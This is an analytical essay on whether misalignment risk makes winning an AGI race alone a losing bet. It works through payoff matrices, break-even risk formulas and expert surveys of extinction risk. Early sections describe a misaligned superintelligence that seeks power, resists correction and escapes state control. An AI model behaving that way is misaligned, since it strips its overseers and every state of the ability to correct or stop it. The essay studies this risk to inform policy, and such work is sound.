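# Whether misalignment risk makes winning an AGI race alone a losing bet

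## What is the argument that winning alone could be a losing bet?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most economically and militarily relevant cognitive work, from writing software to planning operations. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some American strategists expect the first state to build ASI to gain a lasting military advantage over everyone else, so they conclude that the United States should be first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the same expectation but argues against racing. It reasons that a system powerful enough to defeat any army could also ruin the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The paper concludes that such a race defeats its own purpose and that rivals would do better if neither raced.

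A state might lose control of its own AI system because developers do not write out a modern system's goals line by line. They train it, then look at how it behaves. They may train it towards the wrong goal, or train it towards the right one and find that it has learned a different goal that looked the same during training. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers worry more about a misaligned ASI than a misaligned chatbot because power is useful for almost any goal, so a very capable system might seek power and resist correction even if its goal looks harmless. Loss of control means that nobody can correct or stop such a system any longer, which would harm all states. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that experts disagree about how hard loss of control would be to prevent.

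The expectation of a decisive advantage rests mostly on how fast superintelligence could advance military technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a state with superintelligence would in effect employ billions of automated scientists and engineers. He thinks it could make a century of military progress in under a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could open a gap of that size, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI systems take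 over AI research and speed it up. He expects that the leader could disarm even a nuclear power by finding its submarines and mobile launchers with better sensors and sabotaging its forces with tiny drones.

Whether AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage is contested. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) includes a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. Katzke and Futerman themselves attach two conditions to a decisive advantage: the jump in military capability must be very fast, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up with their own projects or interfere before the leader pulled away. Without a decisive advantage, winning is worth less, which removes much of the reason to race.

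### Payoffs and best responses

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. For example, two bakeries on one street might each be deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, customers buy their bread on Saturday and both owners get a day off. If only one opens, it takes the other's customers. If both open, they split the same customers but work longer hours. The payoff matrix below shows these outcomes, with a row for each of bakery A's choices and a column for each of B's. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

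| | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| A closes | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A opens | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the best result, given what the other side does. A does better to open whether B closes (4 against 3) or opens (1 against 0). Opening is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best response to anything the rival might do. B faces the same numbers, so both open and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying closed. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

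Now suppose the neighbours resent a bakery that opens alone on Sundays and do some of their weekday shopping elsewhere. The payoff for opening alone falls from 4 to 2. Closing becomes the best response to a closed rival (3 against 2), while opening remains the best response to an open one (1 against 0). Neither strategy is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one with both shops closed and one with both open. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each owner prefers to stay shut as long as she trusts the other to do the same.

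In another variant, the payoff for opening alone is 4 again, but if both shops open, each owner gets −1. Each owner then wants to do the opposite of what the other does, which makes this a game of chicken.

Racing to AGI corresponds to opening in the bakery example, and restraint to closing. The dispute about AGI is largely about the payoff for racing alone. A state that races alone hopes for a solo victory, in which it builds AGI first, outside any joint project, and keeps control of it. A chance of losing control lowers the value of trying, as the neighbours' resentment did for the lone bakery, but it may or may not lower it enough to change the game.

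### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner expects new technical difficulties in trusting superhuman systems, and thinks a country might have to pause for six months in the middle of the transition to get better assurance of safety. But he considers a safety treaty with China fanciful. He argues that if both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. If the race is tight, he writes, any arms-control equilibrium "seems extremely unstable", at least in the early phase around superintelligence.

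His argument starts with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which cut the American and Soviet arsenals substantially but left each side with thousands of warheads. A side that secretly built more would have gained very little, since the other could still retaliate. Cheating is more dangerous when countries disarm to very low levels or when technology is changing rapidly, because a crash programme can then overmatch everyone who kept their word. He puts AI in the same category. If a lead of months is decisive, the reward for breaking an agreement is enormous, and so is each side's fear that the other will break it.

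He wants an alliance of democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years, which he believes would also allow time for safety work, and to offer China a settlement once it is clear that China cannot win. China would get non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. But he expects that a narrow win would probably be "a pyrrhic victory". The leading advocate of racing therefore accepts that some victories are not worth having, though he blames this on the race being close, while Katzke and Futerman blame it on the race itself.

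The case for racing reached Congress within months, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent its *2024 Report to Congress* to the leaders of both chambers on 19 November 2024. All 12 commissioners had voted for it. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. For this program, the report recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating so that the project would receive national priority. Neither measure addresses how to keep control of the AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what other writers mean by ASI.

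The recommendation was not binding, and in December 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that it had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy. A senior official has since voiced the reasoning behind it. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to chair a new federal "Super Intelligence Force". Days earlier Clayton had rejected a pause in a television interview, saying it made no strategic sense to back away while other countries kept developing the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He described part of the group's purpose as ensuring that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. In game-theory terms, Clayton's objection to a pause is a claim about the best response to a rival that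 races.

### The reply: the same assumptions make racing dangerous

Katzke and Futerman call their argument an internal critique because they borrow the assumptions behind the case for racing, without defending them, and ask what else follows. They assume that ASI would provide a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, more or less rational, and care above all about their own survival, a view that international relations scholars call defensive realism. A government that did not understand ASI, or did not care about survival, would have no particular reason to race for it.

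The argument about loss of control starts with how severe the consequences would be. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten the existence of the state that built it if it slipped out of control. This is hard to dispute if the system is that powerful, so an advocate of racing who assumes it is cannot treat loss of control as a manageable accident.

For the advantage to be decisive, the system has to outclass every other army and advanced AI system at the time, including any plausible coalition of them. Katzke and Futerman think a slow, steady lead is unlikely to achieve that, because the losing side would see it coming and intervene, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. A decisive advantage would more likely come from very rapid improvement, perhaps because AI systems automate AI research and each generation speeds up the next. But control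 is hardest when improvement is rapid, because methods that work on one system may fail on another that is orders of magnitude more capable, and there would be little time to invent new ones. Competition makes control harder still by drawing money and people away from research on control and into research on capability.

The paper explicitly takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It claims only that loss of control is likelier if ASI brings a decisive advantage than if it does not, yet a few paragraphs later it concludes that the probability "is high". The reasoning supports only the comparison, and a risk can be much higher than it would otherwise be and still be small. The argument does have force against Aschenbrenner, though, since he expects the explosive pace that it requires.

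Katzke and Futerman also give two arguments that do not depend on misalignment. First, a rival facing permanent subordination might attack the project before it is finished. Second, whoever controlled a successful ASI would have the same crushing advantage over domestic institutions as over foreign rivals, which could end the liberal democracy the project was meant to defend.

They infer from the three dangers together that the contest is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. If each state would rather nobody built ASI than build it alone, neither has a reason to break an agreement unless it thinks the other is breaking it. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Arranged as their text requires, these give each state 10 under mutual restraint and 1 in a mutual race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival is holding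 back. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint has the higher average payoff whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why they claim that inspections need not be perfect. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an adaptation of the paper for general readers, makes the same point: the worse the consequences of racing, the more uncertainty about the rival a state can tolerate.

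The argument depends heavily on that 0, however. It makes being left behind only one point worse for a state than a mutual race, which is hard to square with the paper's premise that a state counts being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If the 0 becomes −20, restraint requires a p of about 72%. The danger of racing lowers the trust that restraint requires, but the danger of being left behind raises it again, and a decisive military advantage increases both dangers.

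### Five premises

Without the arguments about war and democracy, the case against racing rests on loss of control alone and requires all of the following.

1. *Loss of control is likely enough.* Call its chance when only one state races the solo risk, q, and its chance when both race the race risk, r. Katzke and Futerman write as if any non-negligible danger would make both states prefer restraint. That can't be right in general, because the prize (W, the value of a solo victory relative to mutual restraint) might be large enough to justify a small risk. Racing against a restrained rival becomes a bad bet only when q exceeds a break-even risk.

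2. *Loss of control is much worse than losing to a rival.* Let D be the harm to a state from loss of control, and L the harm when a rival wins and keeps control of its system. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to gamble with the end of mankind. For him D dwarfed L. A government that regards foreign domination as the end of its nation may put the two close together.

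3. *Loss of control harms the builder as much as anybody else.* If most of the damage fell abroad, a ruthless government could discount it. There is an awkward side to this premise too. If the harm reaches every state, then a state that holds back has no shelter from a rival's runaway system.

4. *Restraint is available, and it lowers the risk.* Katzke and Futerman think the enormous data centres that an ASI project needs would give it away. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to get by with much less hardware. Aschenbrenner's objection about breakout belongs here, and it is the point on which he and they differ most sharply.

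5. *Governments believe all this and act on it.* The trust dilemma describes informed, rational states. If a government thinks the risk is negligible, it will see a prisoner's dilemma, or simply a race it can win, and will behave accordingly whatever the true odds are.

### When the rival is racing anyway

Even if premises 1 to 3 all hold, racing may still be a state's best response to a rival that is already racing. Those premises are about whether trying to build AGI alone is better than nobody building it, and once a rival is racing, nobody building it is no longer an option.

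Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build ASI and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back, and it considers that equally bad whether or not China keeps control of the system. A state that cares only about its own survival would build ASI because 10% is the lower risk, even though it knows it is risking human extinction.

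The answer depends on counting Chinese dominance and human extinction as equal losses, so that D equals L. If loss of control is instead three times as bad as Chinese dominance, and a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, then building now has an expected loss, in units of L, of 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.20 × (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.24, which makes it the better choice by a small margin. Both versions also assume that an American ASI, once built and under control, would prevent a Chinese one. If it did not, the United States would be adding its own risk to China's.

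## How likely must loss of control be before winning is not worth it?

Suppose a rival has held back and a state is deciding whether to race anyway. It gains the prize, W, with probability 1 − q, and loses control, at a cost of D, with probability q. Mutual restraint is worth 0, so racing is the better choice only if

(1 − q)W − qD > 0.

Collecting the terms in q gives W > q(W + D), so the break-even risk is

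q = W/(W + D).

If W = 1 and loss of control is exactly as bad as victory is good (D = 1), the break-even risk is 50%. It falls to 10% if loss of control is nine times as bad (D = 9), and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With D = 9, a state should race only if it expects more than nine successes for every failure.

The formula does not supply the ratio of D to W, and working out where that ratio comes from is the harder problem. Decision theorists usually measure how much somebody values an outcome by the gambles they would take to get it. On that approach, "loss of control is nine times as bad as victory is good" and "this state would accept a risk of up to 10%" are two ways of making the same claim. The formula can still be used to show that a government professes one ratio and acts on another.

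### Where the figure of 50% comes from

Hunter Ash, who calls himself about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone can be, argued on social media in 2026 that deterrence cannot work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons and then not use them for fear of retaliation. Ash thinks that building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, so if a rival builds it in secret and keeps control of it, there is no time left to respond. He concludes that the deterrence argument fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

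Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, replied in August 2026 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which derives the break-even formula above. The threshold is 50% only if D equals W. Papenhausen considers a D-to-W ratio of 9 conservative, because loss of control would end human control of the future and probably mean extinction. At that ratio, a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone at any risk above 10%. At a ratio of 99, which Papenhausen finds plausible, the threshold falls to 1%. Grace (2026) had argued more broadly a few months earlier, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor.

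The harm from losing to a rival, L, does not appear in the formula, even though fear of losing is the main reason people give for racing. The formula only compares racing with holding back when the rival is holding back too. If the state races, it either wins or loses control. If it holds back, nobody builds AGI. The rival wins in neither case, so the threshold does not depend on how large L is or on who would be likelier to win if both raced.

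Ash also has a better case here than the reply to his 50% figure suggests. He worries about a rival building in secret, which the break-even risk does not address. It determines whether a state would want to break an agreement it believes the other side is keeping, but not how confident the state must be that the other side is keeping it. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, making it worse to be left behind raised the trust required for restraint without changing the value of racing alone. Papenhausen concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

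The model also assumes that the first ASI can defeat or prevent all later ones, so only the winner's control of its system matters. If another state's ASI could stop a first one that had escaped control, D would be smaller and the threshold higher.

### What is restraint worth?

Setting mutual restraint at 0 treats it as a world that stays much as it is. It might be better or worse than that. Keep the zero at the world as it is today, measure W and D from there, and let R be the value of restraint on the same scale. Racing is then the better choice only if (1 − q)W − qD > R, and the break-even risk becomes (W − R)/(W + D). With W = 1, it takes these values:

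| | R = 0.5 | R = 0 | R = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| D = 9 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| D = 99 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

Racing is worth no risk of losing control if restraint is as good as victory, but worth any risk short of certainty if restraint is as bad as losing control.

Restraint could be worth more than today's world if it came with shared benefits from less dangerous AI, or gave safety researchers more time before a later attempt. States can also bargain over R. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on tamper-resistant devices that would let states prove how they use their AI chips, suggests that a state behind in AI could offer the leader concessions until an agreement was worth accepting.

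The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, gives a reason to set R low. She thinks the most dangerous time is the approach to AGI, when governments do not know how far their rivals have progressed or what they intend to do. She bases this on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, and each starts to fear that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy. She thinks AI makes this worse because progress is in code, datasets and private computing clusters, where outsiders cannot count it as they count missiles. She argues that developing AGI quickly and fairly openly might be safer than drawing the process out. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

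If she is right, an agreement that kept the world in this condition for decades could have a negative R. But her main historical example fits her argument poorly, because the crises she cites, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, took place between 1945 and 1962, after the atomic bomb had arrived, so the technology's arrival did not end the uncertainty. She also wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of racing alone to build it as a secret weapon, and she assumes that they can see enough of one another's work to track progress. The tools she proposes, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware, would also help states check that nobody was racing, so her argument counts mainly against restraint that nobody can verify.

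Her argument also depends on the assumption that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long time for misjudgements to accumulate. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter of the same volume, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his schedule, the ambiguous period would soon end without a pause, and a pause would prolong it. But Brundage also thinks the speed is dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety. Anyone who accepts his dates and his reasoning therefore has grounds for a higher q as well as a lower R.

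### Is conquest nearly as bad as extinction?

Aarne and Petrie put the ratio of D to W far below nine. They give mutual cooperation a value of 1, both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0, and victory a value of at most 1.5. Measured from cooperation, that makes W = 0.5 and D = 1, and the break-even risk is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. (They print the threshold as 1 divided by the value of victory, which would give 67%, but their own inequality gives 33%.)

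The figure of 1.5 is a compromise between two views of what a purely selfish state wants. If the state valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, Aarne and Petrie think victory might be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as cooperation, depending on how much the state could expect to hold anyway. The break-even risk would then be between 50% and 90%. If the state cared mostly about keeping what it has, victory would be worth barely more than cooperation, and the break-even risk would be close to zero.

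They also find that an agreement can survive at risks below the break-even level. The formula assumes that the rival keeps holding back while the other state races, but in their model the rival starts racing as soon as it detects the cheating, so the cheat might lose. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only for a state with at least a 74% chance of winning the resulting race. That figure assumes defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which they concede is probably unrealistic, because states would likely rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Dropping that assumption would make cheating somewhat more tempting, especially when the risk is low.

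It is hard to choose a ratio of D to W without considering conquest, even though conquest does not enter the break-even formula directly, because people judge an unfamiliar disaster by comparing it with the familiar one of defeat. The ratio is the product of two others: how much worse extinction is than conquest (D/L), and how much worse it is to be conquered than it is good to conquer (L/W). Papenhausen assumes that the winner takes what the loser gives up, which sets the second ratio at 1. If extinction is then no worse than conquest, D equals W and the threshold is 50%, as in Ash. But if extinction is three times as bad as conquest, and being conquered is three times as bad as conquering is good, neither of which seems extreme, then D is nine times W and the threshold falls to 10%.

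A leader who expects to die in a defeat may see little difference between conquest and extinction, but most citizens would probably see a large one. A commenter on Papenhausen's post argued that a winning state would be unlikely to wipe out the losers and that most of the losers' values would probably survive, though the winner's political enemies might fare very badly.

Governments have relied on nuclear deterrence for decades, accepting some risk of annihilation to avoid domination, but this doesn't show that they consider the two equally bad. A government that accepts a 5% chance of annihilation to escape certain conquest shows only that it considers annihilation less than 20 times as bad as conquest. It could still agree with Compton that extinction is far worse than conquest.

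### Putting a price on the prize

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones estimates how large a gamble people should take on AI, using figures economists already use to value safety instead of intuition about extinction. They value a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Jones then imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it runs, and asks how long a planner acting for everybody should run it.

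In the first year, running the AI adds 10% of a year's consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing a year of life, which is worth six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is therefore 6% of a year's consumption, less than the gain, so the planner goes ahead. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

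How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth tails off, which economists measure with a parameter, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich the person is. At γ = 2 or more, welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit, even with infinite wealth.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption afterwards | Extinction risk accepted | Break-even risk for infinite wealth |
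|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 8% |

The first four columns are Jones's results. The last column applies the break-even formula to his assumptions, for a single gamble with infinite wealth as the prize. At γ = 2, the value of life in his units is 6 at today's living standards and 7 with infinite wealth, so W = 1, D = 6, and the break-even risk is one in seven. The accepted risks in the fourth column are lower because they mark the point where another year of growth stops being worth its danger, and the gains by then are much smaller than those from infinite wealth.

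The results are also very sensitive to the level of risk. If each year of running the AI carries a 2% chance of extinction, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says both rates are made up, but his range of uncertainty about the danger includes both. A planner with log utility (γ = 1) might therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction or no chance at all, depending on a difference in risk that nobody can currently measure.

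Jones's planner chooses for the whole world and seeks consumption. A state racing alone also wants power, and it is less clear that power has a limit. Diminishing returns would still make a rich country more cautious than a poor one, because its people have more to lose and less to gain. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

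The ceiling does not apply to one kind of benefit, longer lives, because the gain would be in the same units as the loss. Jones finds that large extinction risks can become tolerable if AI lengthens people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this much further, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence then raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk q below 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

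The 97% comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. Bostrom then considers how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by roughly that proportion. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay would have to lower it to about 18%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually only a few years, though it lengthens if people care less about the distant future. A very high risk that hardly falls with time can justify never launching.

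Neither calculation supports a solo race by itself. People would live just as long if the cure for ageing came from a joint project, or from a rival that shared it. If restraint means a few years' delay and then a safer launch, most of the extra life counts towards R as well as W, which weakens the case for racing. Papenhausen doubts that government officials think much about life extension now, though the heads of AI companies might.

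Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and he cites his 2003 work as showing that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

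### What evidence could settle

Suppose two governments agree that racing alone carries a 20% risk of losing control. One thinks losing control would be no worse than winning would be good, so it races. The other thinks it would be nine times as bad, so it holds back. Experiments on AI systems wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about values. If both governments thought losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one expected a 5% risk and the other 20%, they would disagree about a fact, and better evidence on safety could in principle change either one's mind.

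Some of the disagreements about payoffs are also factual. Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a slow or fast approach to AGI is more likely to end in disaster, which is a matter of forecasting, as is the claim that superintelligence would cure ageing. How a government should act on such forecasts depends on value judgments about whose lives to count and how much people who already have plenty of wealth or power would gain from more. These judgments explain much of the difference between Papenhausen's 1% and Bostrom's 97%.

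If researchers could show that the solo risk was well under 1%, it would fall below nearly all of these thresholds, and loss of control would be a weak argument against racing alone. A risk well above 50% would rule out a solo race for most governments, except those that place a very high value on territory or longer lives. If the risk were between these levels, governments could agree on how large it was and still make opposite choices.

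## How large is the risk, and how much does a race add?

No government has finished an AGI project, so nobody can count how often such projects go wrong. Most of what is known about the solo risk, q, comes from asking researchers what they expect. The increment that a race adds, r − q, is harder to estimate because it compares two futures, and at most one of them will happen. The main evidence comes from formal models of rivals who can trade safety for speed, and from the behaviour of AI companies, which already compete.

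### What researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024; journal version 2025) reports the research group AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 respondents who received it gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A long tail of high answers raised the mean. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

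Grace and colleagues randomly assigned other respondents to one of two different versions of the question. Some estimated the chance of the same outcome within 100 years. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, which is about as close as a large survey has come to asking about loss of control. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that all three versions had a median of 5% or 10%, and treats this as a sign that the answers are robust. But the control version had the higher median, 10%, even though any disaster caused by a failure of control is also a disaster caused by advances in AI. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar views, so the more specific wording probably raised the answers. The difference matters because, with W = 1, a break-even risk of 5% corresponds to a D of 19 and one of 10% to a D of 9.

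AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people after excluding those invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less. He asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers, since the field can't agree on anything.

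Suppose a government could use these answers as estimates of q. At Papenhausen's D-to-W ratio of nine, the break-even risk is 10%, which is also the median answer. About half the answers would then imply that racing alone is a bad bet.

A government that thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean of their estimates, not the median, because the value of racing against a restrained rival, (1 − q)W − qD, changes by the same amount for every extra percentage point of risk. With W = 1 and D = 9, a risk of 18% makes racing worth 0.82 − 1.62 = −0.80, a loss almost as large as the prize. But high answers have a large effect on the mean, and a respondent who writes 50% may simply have no idea.

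The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) announced a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Most thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey.

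### Who answers, and what they know

With a 10% response rate, the results could be heavily skewed by who chose to answer, since researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about AI's future. The sample may also be biased in the other direction. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks it probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. Those researchers see the most capable systems first, though they also have careers and shares tied to those systems.

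An extreme case shows how much selection can matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a lightly adapted version of the 2023 question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the figure for AI researchers. The study attributes the gap partly to who attends such events, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

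Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the AI Impacts questions and quoted the worry that speculation about the distant future distracts from harms AI already does. AI Impacts defends the survey by saying that it also asks every respondent a separate question about how good or bad advanced AI will be, with "extremely bad" as one possible outcome. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A single odd wording therefore does not explain the high answers, though all the questions mention extinction and none gives respondents a way to work out a probability.

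It is also unclear how far these researchers' expertise extends to AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Someone who can make a model more accurate may not have thought about how a far more capable one might resist correction. But specialists in AI safety have chosen a career that makes most sense if the danger is large, so relying on them instead would replace unfamiliarity with selection bias.

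Specialists disagree about the size of the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing recklessly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, with no timeframe, according to Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a published estimate of below 0.01% from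 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. Her objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify using 0% instead. A government deciding whether to race must act on some estimate of the risk, and 0% is no easier to test.

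Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys. Their answer should therefore not count as a separate expert estimate.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a team at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The team could not describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule extinction out, and gave no overall probability. The difficulty of killing everybody is more relevant to D than to q, because a state could lose control even if most people survived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large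 international panel, cites the 2023 survey alongside philosophical work on extinction and disempowerment. Governments have to rely on opinions and arguments like these because there is no accident rate to consult.

### From a survey answer to q

The AI Impacts question does not measure q, even if every respondent is well informed and honest. It covers every way AI might cause the outcome, including deliberate misuse, and it doesn't assume that anyone builds AGI. Respondents also have to guess whether states will race, cooperate or regulate. One reader of Hanania's post suggested that some optimistic forecasters assume governments will step in.

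Loss of control could account for much less than the total risk from AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. But when asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, both ahead of misalignment.

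An invented example shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose a researcher answers 10%, attributes 70% of that to loss of control, and sees an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI. Her chance of loss of control if AGI is built is then 0.10 × 0.70/0.80, or 8.75%. That figure is an average of q and r, weighted by how likely she thinks a race is. If she thinks a race is 75% likely, then 0.25q + 0.75r = 8.75%. Her answer of 10% is therefore consistent with a q of 5% and an r of 10%, in which case a race doubles the danger, but also with a q of 8% and an r of 9%, in which case a race hardly matters.

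One published estimate does come with a condition about racing. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to a news report cited by Klainerman. This is closer to r than to q. To calculate how much a race adds, we would also need Williams's estimate for the case where one state goes ahead and the others hold back.

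In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They call 15% evidence-based and cite three findings: median forecasts of about 5% for extinction, the 38% to 51% of surveyed researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, and an older survey in which respondents gave bad and extremely bad outcomes a combined probability of 31%.

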